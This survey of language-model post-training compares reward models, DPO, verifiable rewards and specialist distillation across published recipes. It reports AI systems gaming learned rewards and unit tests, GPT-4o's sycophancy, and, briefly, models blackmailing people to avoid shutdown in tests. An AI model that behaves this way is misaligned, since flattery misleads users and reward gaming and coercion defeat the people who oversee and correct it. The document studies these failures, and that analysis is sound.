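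The risk from a grader's mistakes also depends on how the developer uses it. DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each question, kept the ones that passed and fine-tuned the model on them, so each solution passed by mistake added one bad example to a large dataset. If the same grader supplied the reward in a long reinforcement learning run, the policy would have repeated chances to find answers that the grader wrongly accepts, and training would reinforce them.

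In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) score answers to questions about images one criterion at a time. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as the time shown on a clock, a language model extracts that value from the answer and a program compares it with the target. The language model sees neither the target nor the image, because it might copy the target or work out the time from the image, and so credit the policy with an answer the policy never gave. A language model judges the criteria that have no definite value. An answer that fails any essential criterion gets a reward of zero, so the benzene answer in the example would have received zero instead of 0.66.

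With a 30-billion-parameter policy, this method scored between 0.8 and 1.7 points higher than RLVR across 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data. Yu and colleagues picked the saved version of each policy that did best on those same benchmarks, which probably inflates the scores of both methods. In their audits, the split also reduced wrongly accepted answers.

Under one rule for what counts as verifiable, the program must check a value taken from the answer, never a language model's judgment of the answer. Otherwise, a developer could turn any judgment into "true" or "false" and call the comparison verification. By that rule, DeepSeek's grader was a reward model, because it was instructed to compare both the reasoning and the conclusion with the reference, and it output a judgment on both.

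## Which of these methods do published training recipes use?

Most recent recipes combine several of these methods. Developers train reasoning, programming and agent skills mainly with verifiers, and still rely on learned evaluators for chat, writing and parts of safety. DPO was a standard stage in the open recipes of 2024, but most of the leading ones no longer use it. In 2026 several developers began to train a separate model for each kind of task and then merge these models into one, which makes it harder to tell what a reward model contributed to the final model.

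The recipes in the table cover post-training, everything developers do to a language model after pretraining. "Fine-tuning" here means supervised fine-tuning. In rejection sampling, a model writes several answers to each prompt, an evaluator scores them, and only the best go into the next round of fine-tuning. In distillation, one model learns to imitate another. Lambert and Timbers (2026) judge in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that recipes changed more in the past year than in the three years before.

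| Model | Date | Stages after pretraining | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Fine-tuning; rounds of rejection sampling, with PPO added later | Two reward models trained on people's comparisons |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Six rounds of rejection sampling, fine-tuning and DPO | Rejection sampling: a reward model. DPO: preference pairs |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | Fine-tuning; DPO; RLVR | DPO: preference pairs. RLVR: answer matching and instruction checks |
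| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Fine-tuning; reinforcement learning; fine-tuning on filtered answers; reinforcement learning | Verifiers in both reinforcement learning stages, plus two reward models at the end of the last one |
| Olmo 3 | December 2025 | Fine-tuning; DPO; RLVR | DPO: preference pairs. RLVR: mainly checks on math, code and instructions |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | January 2026 | Fine-tuning; specialist training; distillation | Specialists: tests, programs and a language model as judge. Distillation: the specialists, plus an outcome reward by default |
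| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Fine-tuning; reinforcement learning for reasoning, then agent tasks, then general use; distillation | Reasoning and agent tasks: judge models, tests and other checks. General use: rules, classic and generative reward models. Distillation: earlier versions of the model |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | Specialist fine-tuning and reinforcement learning; distillation | Specialists: rules, tests and a generative reward model. Distillation: the specialists |
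| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | Fine-tuning; RLVR; specialist training and distillation, twice | RLVR: a broad mix of environments. Specialists: tests, judges and a generative reward model. Distillation: the specialists |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | October 2026 | Fine-tuning; RLVR and RLHF together; specialist training; distillation in two stages | Verifiers and reward models, then the specialists |

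### Meta's reward models as filters

A developer can use a reward model without running reinforcement learning against it. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta describes collecting people's comparisons in batches and training better reward models as the batches came in, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Its researchers used only rejection sampling up to the fourth version of the model. After that, they ran PPO on the model produced by each round of rejection sampling before sampling again.

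Rejection sampling considers many answers to a prompt, while Meta's version of PPO generated only one. The gain from rejection sampling depends on how far the best answer in a batch scores above a typical one, so Meta plotted the highest and median reward for batches of up to 100 answers. Meta sampled only from its largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on the answers the reward model picked. The smaller models therefore learned from a reward model that never scored their own answers.

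For Llama 3, Meta dropped PPO. In each of six rounds, it used a reward model to select the best new answers, fine-tuned the model on them, and then applied DPO. The best models from each round wrote the answers for the next. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that DPO trained mainly on the most recent human comparisons because these were between answers from the previous round's best models, and so resembled what the current policy would write. Experiments by Tang and colleagues, published the same year, also suggest training on data close to the current policy's output. Meta set $\beta$ to 0.1, the value Rafailov and colleagues had used on much smaller models.

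Meta left formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends an answer, out of the DPO loss after finding that the model sometimes repeated the end of its answer or stopped abruptly. These tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected answer, so the standard loss pushes their probability up and down at the same time.

Meta had also tried PPO, but found that DPO took less computing power on large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. This was Meta's judgment of its own setup rather than a controlled test, and the controlled tests by Xu and colleagues and by Ivison and colleagues mostly favored PPO. Still, it shows that a well-funded laboratory could choose DPO on its merits.

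Llama 3 kept human comparisons of answers (part A of the reward-modeling bet) and a separate model that scores unseen answers (part B). It replaced reinforcement learning against the score (part C) with supervised training on the highest-scoring answers.

### The open three-stage recipe

Tülu 3 ran fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR in that order, and its developers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) have kept the order since. OLMo 2 used almost the same recipe. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the team still trained reward models on preference data before starting RLVR. In Tülu 3, initializing PPO's critic from such a model had been useful. RLVR modestly improved the smallest OLMo 2 model, raising its average score on ten benchmarks from 40.6 after DPO to 42.7. The 13-billion-parameter model needed several rounds of RLVR. After the first, it did worse in mathematics than an earlier development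 version, and the team finished with a run on MATH problems alone.

Olmo 3 is a reasoning model, and its developers tested whether DPO was still useful. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further fine-tuning on only the preferred answers made the model worse on every test, while DPO on the pairs improved it. The useful information was in the contrast between the two answers. The team then ran 1,000 steps of RLVR on a 7-billion-parameter model, once straight after fine-tuning and once after fine-tuning and DPO. The version with DPO had the best overall results, and RLVR raised its average over ten benchmark scores from 72.7 to 74.1.

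In the Interconnects podcast episode *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers tells Lambert that DPO starts to disappear from the leading recipes with DeepSeek-R1, and that Olmo 3 is the exception. Both men worked on Olmo 3. Lambert says its recipe is simple partly because a complicated one needs many teams working in parallel, and Ai2 could not expand as large companies do. He also doubts that DeepSeek's approach, which puts reinforcement learning first, would have helped models of 7 to 30 billion parameters.

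Published recipes show that DPO has disappeared from large training runs, and that large developers now use preferences as one of several rewards in reinforcement learning. This isn't clear evidence against the DPO loss itself, because nobody has published a test that trains the same large model with and without a DPO stage and holds everything else fixed.

### DeepSeek-R1's last 400 steps

DeepSeek-R1 became famous for verifiable rewards, but DeepSeek also trained the main model it released against two learned reward models. R1-Zero, trained without human examples, was a separate model. DeepSeek first fine-tuned R1's base model on several thousand examples of reasoning written in a conversational style, then applied reinforcement learning with verifiers. Next, it sampled answers from the resulting model, filtered them and fine-tuned again, adding writing and general questions. Training ended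 with a second stage of reinforcement learning.

In that last stage, the reward depended on the question:

- Mathematics, programming and logic questions went to verifiers, as for R1-Zero.
- General questions went to one of the two reward models, depending on whether they came from the helpfulness or the safety data.
- Every answer also earned a reward for keeping its reasoning in the intended language.

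The helpfulness reward model, trained on the 66,000 pairs that DeepSeek-V3 labeled, scored only the final answer so that it would interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety reward model, trained on 106,000 prompts, scored the reasoning as well, because harmful content can appear there too. Both were used only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps.

The model's scores on general chat rose sharply over the stage, from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose only from 78.1 to 79.8 percent. The earlier stage of reinforcement learning, which used verifiers, had roughly the opposite effect. It raised AIME accuracy from 59.0 to 74.0 percent but AlpacaEval 2.0 only from 50.1 to 55.8, and Arena-Hard fell from 77.0 to 73.2.

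The reward models are the most likely cause of most of the jump in chat scores, because the earlier verifier-only stage had moved those scores very little. But the last stage also used verifiers for all 1,700 steps, and *DeepSeek-R1* does not include a version that went through that stage without reward models, so they may not account for the whole gain. Some skills that verifiers cover improved as well. The model's Codeforces rating rose from 1746 to 2029, and its score for following checkable instructions rose from 78.1 to 83.3 percent.

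It is less certain that people would have noticed a gain of that size, because language models judge both chat benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3 also labeled the training pairs using the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, one of the two benchmarks, so the reward model learned what a language model prefers when given that prompt. The AlpacaEval score is corrected for length, so the gain there isn't merely the result of longer answers.

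A language model made the comparisons, but DeepSeek used human annotation to create fine-tuning examples for tasks without a reliable reward.

### Merging specialists

DeepSeek-R1's mixed last stage had a drawback that grew as developers added more kinds of tasks. Lambert and Timbers write that combining mathematics, programming and agent tasks in one reinforcement learning run eventually improves some skills at the expense of others. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds that, with many environments, each field contributes only a few examples to any batch. Training one specialist per field avoids both problems and lets separate teams work at the same time, but developers must then combine the specialists.

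DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, was an intermediate step. According to Lambert and Timbers, DeepSeek fine-tuned a single model on answers from six specialist models, then trained it with one mixed run of GRPO. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes using multi-teacher on-policy distillation in place of that run, and DeepSeek and NVIDIA scaled the method up to more than ten teachers each.

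The model in training, called the student, writes an answer to a prompt from one field, say programming. The software gives that answer to the programming specialist, the teacher, and looks up how probable the teacher would have made each token. Every token then gets its own advantage:

$$\hat A_t=\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_S(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the teacher and the student. If the student gives a token a probability of 40 percent and the teacher gives it 80 percent, the advantage is $\log 2\approx+0.69$, and the update makes the token more likely. If the student gives it 30 percent and the teacher gives it 3 percent, the advantage is about −2.30. If both give it the same probability, the advantage is zero.

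This update, averaged over the student's own answers, reduces $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T)$. RLHF uses the same divergence as its drift penalty, but with a reference model in place of the teacher and a reward to balance against it. The signal is much denser than a verifier's, which gives one number for an answer that may be thousands of tokens long. GRPO needs a group of answers to each question to compute an advantage, but distillation needs only one, and NVIDIA found no benefit from using more.

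*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, not only for the token the student chose, because the single-token version is noisy and can make training unstable. NVIDIA kept the single-token version for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), but in the second stage it blended 20 percent of the teacher's probabilities with 80 percent of the student's. This keeps a token's advantage from falling below $\log 0.8\approx-0.22$, however low the teacher's probability for that token.

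Distillation works best on skills the student already sometimes shows. In two rounds, Nemotron 3 Ultra closed 88 percent of the gap to its teacher on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, rising from 65.8 to 71.7 percent against the teacher's 72.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it closed only 17 percent of the gap, rising from 25.6 to 26.7 percent against the teacher's 32.1. NVIDIA attributes the smaller gain to the reasoning teacher having learned from many worked solutions that the student never saw, while the teacher can only comment on answers the student writes. Plain RLVR has a similar limit, since it can reinforce only solutions that the policy sometimes finds.

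NVIDIA improved distillation for agent tasks by first lightly fine-tuning the student on the teacher's own kind of data. The student then scored 46.7 on GDPval, a benchmark of professional office work, compared with 35.3 without this warm-up and 49.5 for the teacher. The warm-up barely changed the student's score on Humanity's Last Exam.

Not every recipe merges specialists this way. According to Lambert and Timbers, MAI-Thinking-1, a model Microsoft released in June 2026, combines three specialists by fine-tuning on their written reasoning and then runs a final reinforcement learning stage, a recipe closer to DeepSeek-R1's. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, goes from fine-tuning to a single joint reinforcement learning stage.

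### What rewarded the teachers

The merging step needs no reward model or verifier. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists into one model, with the divergence from the teachers as the entire training objective. MiMo-V2-Flash is a partial exception because by default it adds an advantage computed from outcome rewards.

But a model can be shaped by a reward even if its last training step doesn't use one. In the algebra behind DPO, the RLHF objective for any reward function equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy for that reward. Suppose a chat teacher had trained against a reward model until it reached $\pi^*$ exactly. A student that minimizes this KL divergence from the teacher then maximizes the RLHF objective for the teacher's reward model, even though that model never scores the student's answers.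 Real teachers stop well short of $\pi^*$, so the match is only approximate. If the teacher has learned to exploit its evaluator, the student will also learn to write that way.

NVIDIA's reports give the most detail on what rewarded the teachers. The software engineering teacher for Nemotron 3 Ultra received a reward of 1 or 0 from hidden tests. To keep it from copying the official fix, NVIDIA deleted later versions of the code from its workspace and blocked downloads from GitHub. NVIDIA trained a separate safety teacher to resist malicious instructions hidden in documents, and a program set its reward by checking whether the teacher had called the tool the attacker wanted. The search teacher learned by fine-tuning on examples, without a reward.

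NVIDIA trained the chat teacher with several rounds of RLHF against a generative reward model. It had noticed that larger and more capable policies exploited weaknesses in the reward model more often, particularly when the reward model was smaller or weaker than the policy. Judges that reason before scoring reduced the problem but didn't remove it, so NVIDIA built a new judge from the Ultra model itself. NVIDIA's observation seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that a policy five times larger did not overoptimize any sooner. NVIDIA's models are far larger, and Gao and colleagues had warned that their own policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. However, NVIDIA describes only a tendency, not a measured curve.

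By contrast, NVIDIA used a learned evaluator as a supplement when training the teacher for instruction following and factual accuracy. That teacher learned mainly from checks on whether it had met the user's constraints and whether it had declined to answer when unsure. NVIDIA added RLHF data to keep it from overfitting to those checks and losing its general helpfulness.

For Nemotron 3.5 Super, released in October 2026, NVIDIA moved RLHF earlier as well. The general reinforcement learning stage sends each answer to a verifier or a reward model, depending on the task. An alignment teacher then trains mainly by RLHF, on data that include newly collected preferences. Its judge compares each answer with a fixed one from Gemma 4, an open Google model, and averages scores on separate criteria. This teacher received 20 percent of the prompts in the first merging stage and 30 percent in the second,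 which works out to about 27 percent of all merging prompts. This is the closest these reports come to measuring how much of a finished model comes from RLHF, though it leaves out the general stage. Language models also helped to reward other teachers, for example by checking mathematics and science answers.

NVIDIA is also the clearest case of a developer that still trains on people's comparisons. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), an earlier model, uses RLHF data that include HelpSteer3, a collection of human preference annotations, and user votes from Chatbot Arena. Its generative reward model compares every pair of answers to a prompt, and a bonus for concision applies only if quality is maintained. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) kept RLHF as a separate stage after RLVR and software engineering, to improve how the model interacts with users.

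DeepSeek moved further from the classic design with DeepSeek-V4, dropping reward models that output a single number. Rules and tests reward what is easy to verify, and a generative reward model with rubrics judges the rest. The model being trained also serves as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and its answers together. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, had trained the two parts of Rubric-ARM in turn so that neither had to adapt while the other was changing. DeepSeek argues that combining the roles makes scoring more robust, since the judge can use all of the model's reasoning ability, and that the method needs only a "minimal set" of human annotations, which could mean hundreds or tens of thousands. A model that grades its own kind of answer may also miss the same errors it makes when answering, and only outside annotations can correct that.

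*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, uses all the kinds of evaluator. Its reasoning stage covers mathematics, science, code and problems solved with tools, and each answer gets a pass or fail. Judge models grade some of the answers, so even this stage doesn't rely only on programmatic checks. The developers removed a divergence penalty from this stage to speed up improvement. Agent training gets its rewards from over 10,000 software engineering environments, along with terminal and search tasks.

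In the general stage, GLM-5's developers wanted answers that are free of basic errors, sound natural and empathetic, and do well at particular tasks such as translation or role-play. They combined rules, classic reward models and generative reward models, and their reasons for doing so match the experiments on each method fairly well. Rules are precise but cover little. Classic reward models give steady scores with little compute but are easier to exploit, while generative ones are harder to exploit but give noisier scores. The developers also used answers written by human experts, because training only on model-written text made the style wordier and more formulaic.

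Running these stages one after another can make a model lose some of what it learned in the earlier ones. GLM-5's training therefore ends with distillation from its own earlier versions, including those from the end of the reasoning and general stages. Learned reward models had shaped some of the behavior this recovers.

MiMo-V2-Flash used a language model with detailed rubrics and reference answers to reward helpfulness and safety. Its merging step, in which a student model learns from teacher models, raised the student's AIME 2025 score from 89.3 to 94.1 percent, slightly above its teacher's. On Arena-Hard, the student's score rose from 50.0 to 54.1 on hard prompts but fell from 90.1 to 86.2 on creative writing. For both Arena-Hard categories, the best teacher available was the student's own earlier version, so there was no stronger specialist to learn from.

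### What closed laboratories disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about how they train their models. The most informative account came after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in late April 2025. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI fine-tunes a model on answers written by people or by existing models, then runs reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like them.

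The update had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that its combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch check for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

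The episode is closer to the robot hand of 2017 than to the boat race. Users apparently liked the flattering answers when they rated them, so more ratings of the same kind would not have fixed the reward, even if it had predicted them perfectly. However, OpenAI made several changes in the same update and did not publish a test of the new signal by itself.

The GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, describes how OpenAI trained the model to be less sycophantic. OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. No simple program can recognize flattery, so the scoring must have depended on judgment by people or a model.

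Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, both from November 2025, are briefer. Anthropic lists reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback among its methods. Google lists human-preference data alongside instruction examples and reinforcement learning data. These statements show that human preferences played a part in training, but they are consistent with both InstructGPT's recipe and DeepSeek-V4's. They don't specify how many comparisons people made, what share of the reward those comparisons determined, or whether the comparisons trained a classic reward model, a generative judge or the policy itself through DPO.

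## What are the arguments that reward modeling has lost ground, and that it has not?

Critics of reward modeling mostly argue that optimizing against a learned score fails sooner than optimizing against a real outcome, and that developers have shifted their computing power accordingly. Defenders reply that reward modeling survives in DPO, chat training and AI judges. Both sides are partly right because they use "reward model" to mean different things.

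### What if AlphaGo had used human feedback?

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, posted *RLHF is just barely RL*. His main example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which learned by playing games and being rewarded for wins. He imagined its developers instead collecting 100,000 human opinions on which of two board positions looked better, and training the program against a reward model fitted to those opinions. Karpathy expected this to fail, because a position that looks good to people may be a losing one. Worse, the reward model, being a large network, would by chance give high scores to some terrible positions, and the program would soon find them.

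He argued that language models trained with RLHF have the same problems. A developer can train for a few hundred or a few thousand steps before the model starts to game the reward model, sometimes by answering with "the" over and over. He concluded that RLHF lacks the long optimization toward the actual goal that makes reinforcement learning powerful.

The overoptimization experiments of Gao and colleagues support Karpathy's account of the weakness of learned reward models. But his example of Go is a convenient one, because anyone can compute who won, and Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks where success can't be computed. Karpathy saw this difficulty, and asked how anyone would give an objective reward for summarizing an article, telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python. Tests can now settle much of the question of whether the rewritten code is correct, but developers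 still depend on learned judges for jokes and summaries.

Karpathy also called RLHF a net benefit because judging is often easier than producing, an assumption that Leike and colleagues had relied on in 2018. For example, a person who would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips can still pick the best of several. He accepted this assumption but rejected the idea of optimizing hard against a reward model (part C of the bet).

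### Human judgment as a ceiling

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, object to what they call human prejudgment, in which an expert decides whether an agent's action is good before anyone has seen its consequences. They argue that this limits the agent's performance because it can't discover strategies that the expert undervalues. To get past that limit, they say, agents need grounded rewards, which are signals from the environment, such as a student's exam results for a language tutor.

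People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who ate a cake can report whether it tasted good, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. Silver and Sutton's main example of what becomes possible is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

Raters can recognize better answers than they could produce, so the ceiling their judgment sets is higher than it sounds. Silver and Sutton also bring back a learned reward. If a user asks an agent to "improve my fitness", something has to decide which measurements matter. They suggest a neural network that turns the agent's interactions with the user and the environment into a single number, based for example on heart rate, sleep and steps. They would then fine-tune it on the user's satisfaction. The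 proposal keeps parts B and C, because the network is a separate model of what the user wants and the agent trains against it, but it replaces comparisons of answers with feedback on results.

Grounded signals can also mislead. Silver and Sutton count likes among them, and OpenAI had added thumbs-up ratings as a signal when ChatGPT became sycophantic. Byrnes (2025), replying the same month in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agreed that powerful future agents would resemble DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero more than today's language models, but strongly disputed that anyone knows how to make such agents follow commands or care about human welfare. Silver and Sutton expect users to correct a faulty reward step by step, and they concede that this guarantees nothing. Users would also have to notice the fault, which is hard when the agent is flattering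 them.

### Can raters keep up?

By 2026 some commentators were asking whether RLHF was finished. Rodriguez (2026), in *The End of RLHF?*, argues that human raters are slow and expensive, that they often disagree, and that they might reject a brilliant but unorthodox proof because they don't understand it. He concludes that RLHF doesn't scale because it can grow only as fast as people can work.

The objection about speed is weak because people need to judge only a small sample, and much of the feedback no longer comes from them, as Lambert notes in the lecture slides *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026). But using AI feedback to solve the speed problem means giving up part A, people's comparisons. The unorthodox proof is a better objection, since hiring more raters won't help if none of them can follow the argument.

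Leike, the lead author of the 2018 plan, has raised a similar worry. In a July 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he described experiments from his time at OpenAI in which a small model stood in for the human rater and a larger model trained on its labels. The larger model surpassed the small one on ordinary language tasks but barely improved on it at reward modeling. Leike called this some evidence that RLHF will not scale, because people will become weak supervisors once models become more capable than they are. He added that this was an argument by analogy, since people are not small models, and that raters at the time could usually still tell a good answer from a bad one.

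Part D, AI help with judging, was supposed to solve this. Leike's team trained a model to point out flaws in code, and it missed far fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT. But when people used it to decide whether a program was correct, the gain in their accuracy was too small to rule out chance. In January 2026, by then at Anthropic, Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that he was more optimistic about alignment than ever. He also reported little progress on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no crisp right answer, although his colleagues had focused their research on AI-assisted judging on these tasks for much of 2025.

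### Does computing power measure importance?

Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published in December 2025, makes a different argument. It describes supervised fine-tuning and RLHF as short stages that need little computation. RLVR, Karpathy wrote, trains against objective rewards that a model can't game, so it can run much longer, and it absorbed computing power that laboratories had meant for pretraining. Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* sums up the field's focus as RLHF and PPO in 2022, and RLVR and GRPO in 2025. Judged by the computation and attention it gets, reward modeling has lost ground.

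But reward modeling never accounted for much of the computation. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the reinforcement learning step for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, yet people strongly preferred its answers to GPT-3's. A stage's share of computation therefore doesn't measure how much it improves the answers. A stage can also grow in absolute terms while its share shrinks. In Lambert's figures, preference data grew from about 100,000 examples for InstructGPT to about a million for Tülu 3, one of the first models trained with RLVR.

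The number of training steps is better evidence on the narrower question of how much a model can be optimized against a reward before the reward fails. Leike and colleagues hoped in 2018 that developers could use ever stronger learning algorithms with the same reward model. If RLHF runs are short because longer ones go wrong, as Karpathy says, that hope has largely not been met.

But his premise that nobody can game RLVR's rewards is false. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, treats passing unit tests as a proxy for working code, just as user ratings are a proxy for helpful conversation. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports that some developers who train models to follow checkable instructions have added a learned preference model or an AI judge to stop the policy from gaming the checks, which takes extra memory and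 computation.

Long agent tasks give learned judges another use, because a single pass or fail at the end gives every step the same credit. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes some methods that use AI judges to infer a reward for each step, and others, including its own, that replace those judges with formal checks.

Lambert, who helped to name RLVR, defends RLHF by pointing to its continued use. His textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, states that reasoning models "still utilize large amounts of RLHF". Published recipes show that RLHF is still used, but he gives no figure for "large amounts" and counts AI feedback as RLHF. His 2026 slides add that human preferences are evolving far more slowly than the rest of the field and have left the industry's "central gaze". Karpathy also thinks attention has moved away from RLHF.

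### Is DPO reward modeling or a descendant of it?

In the subtitle of their 2023 DPO paper, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, Rafailov and colleagues defended the view that reward modeling has not lost ground. On this argument, a DPO policy is a reward model stored in a different form, because one can recover a reward from it.

Recovering a reward from a policy is not enough to show that its training was reward modeling, because the recovery works for any reward. Suppose a verifier gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones, and the penalty strength $\beta$ is 1. The best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by $e$, and the logarithm of that factor is the original reward difference of 1. This policy has an implicit reward in the same sense as one trained with direct preference optimization, even though nobody compared any answers.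 The same calculation works for a language model fine-tuned on recipes, so if having an implicit reward were enough, all training would be reward modeling.

DPO is distinctive in fitting its implicit reward to comparisons. It inherits this from reward modeling, but it gives up the separate model that Leike and colleagues wanted to test before use. With DPO, by the time there is a reward to test, the policy has already trained on it. DPO is better described as a descendant of reward modeling, except when developers use the implicit reward to label new answers, as Lin and colleagues did.

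### How much can the term cover?

Researchers use the term "reward modeling" for much more than DPO. Xu, Liu and colleagues apply it to their rubric writer and judge, and DeepSeek applied it to a grader that works from reference answers. Leike's 2026 essay also uses the term loosely. In tests, some earlier models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. To stop this, Anthropic made supervised examples, prompts for reinforcement learning and "synthetic reward modeling data". The word "synthetic" suggests that models produced the data. Leike reports that the problem fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward, but he doesn't separate the effects of the three methods, so the improvement can't be credited to reward modeling alone.

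Whether reward modeling has survived depends heavily on the definition:

| What counts as reward modeling | Basic DPO | AI judge with a rubric | Unit tests | What would show that it had ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: a separate network learns from people's comparisons, and reinforcement learning maximizes its score | No | No | No | Developers stop training such networks or stop optimizing against them |
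| Broad: any learned model scores answers for training | No, unless a model labels the pairs | Yes | No | All feedback comes from people, programs or measurements |
| Unlimited: anything evaluates answers for training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing, as long as training uses feedback |

If the definition of a reward model has no limits, even the score in the game CoastRunners counts as one, and the claim that reward modeling persists is uninformative because it can't be false. Under the narrow definition the claim could be false, but that definition is strict enough to exclude Llama 3, whose developers trained a reward model on human comparisons but used it only to select answers.

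Under the broad definition, the claim that reward modeling has kept its place could fail in principle, but in practice it will hold as long as people want essays and advice from AI systems and no program can grade them. The definition's weakness is that it doesn't mention people, so a model trained only on another model's ratings would count as a reward model, even if those ratings had drifted far from what users want.

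The 2018 bet was about users' intentions, so a definition of reward modeling in keeping with it would require a learned evaluator that developers check against people's judgments and correct when the two disagree. It wouldn't matter much whether the evaluator writes an assessment before giving a score. By this standard, an AI judge could be a successor to the reward model of 2017, while a conventional reward model trained on unchecked AI labels might not be.

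### Would verifiable rewards have come anyway?

Another defense of learned reward models is that they made RLVR possible, even if it has since overtaken them. Lambert's textbook calls RLHF the precursor of reinforcement learning for reasoning. RLVR mainly changes the source of the reward, so developers could reuse their RLHF algorithms, their experience, and their software for sampling and scoring answers.

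The same book contains good evidence against the idea that RLHF was necessary. Rewarding correct answers is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning, and researchers were applying versions of it to language models by 2022. One method, STaR, had a model write out its reasoning, kept the solutions that reached the right answer and fine-tuned the model on them. VinePPO later used PPO with right-or-wrong rewards for mathematics. These early methods either didn't scale or improved mathematics and coding at the expense of other abilities.

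Lambert cites several sources suggesting that reinforcement learning for reasoning became viable only with the leading models of about 2024. If so, RLVR depended on better pretrained models and would probably have arrived at about the same time without RLHF. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also needed no preference training, although DeepSeek had earlier used GRPO with a learned reward model.

Christiano took a similar position on ChatGPT, in the comments on his January 2023 post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. A critic argued that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and so had helped start a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought someone else would probably have developed it, and that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence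 by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16. The critic later cited Microsoft's hostile Bing chatbot, which an outside observer guessed had been built without RLHF, as a sign that supervised training was no substitute.

Christiano found the most compelling argument against his own work's impact to be that researchers could have waited, since most follow-up methods to RLHF hadn't worked well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only on later models. He had expected debate and task decomposition, two ways for AI to help people judge difficult work, to become interesting on a small version of GPT-3, and was off by about a factor of 100. RLVR's history fits this pattern. RLHF probably gave some laboratories a head start, but the evidence that RLVR needed it is weak.

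Even if RLVR had needed RLHF, that would be a reason to credit reward modeling, but not evidence of how much developers use it now. Leike makes a separate claim about its legacy. In a May 2026 post reproduced in traeai's *Jan Leike on X*, he wrote that RLHF on language models had made alignment work "a lot more practical". That could be true even if laboratories stopped training reward models.
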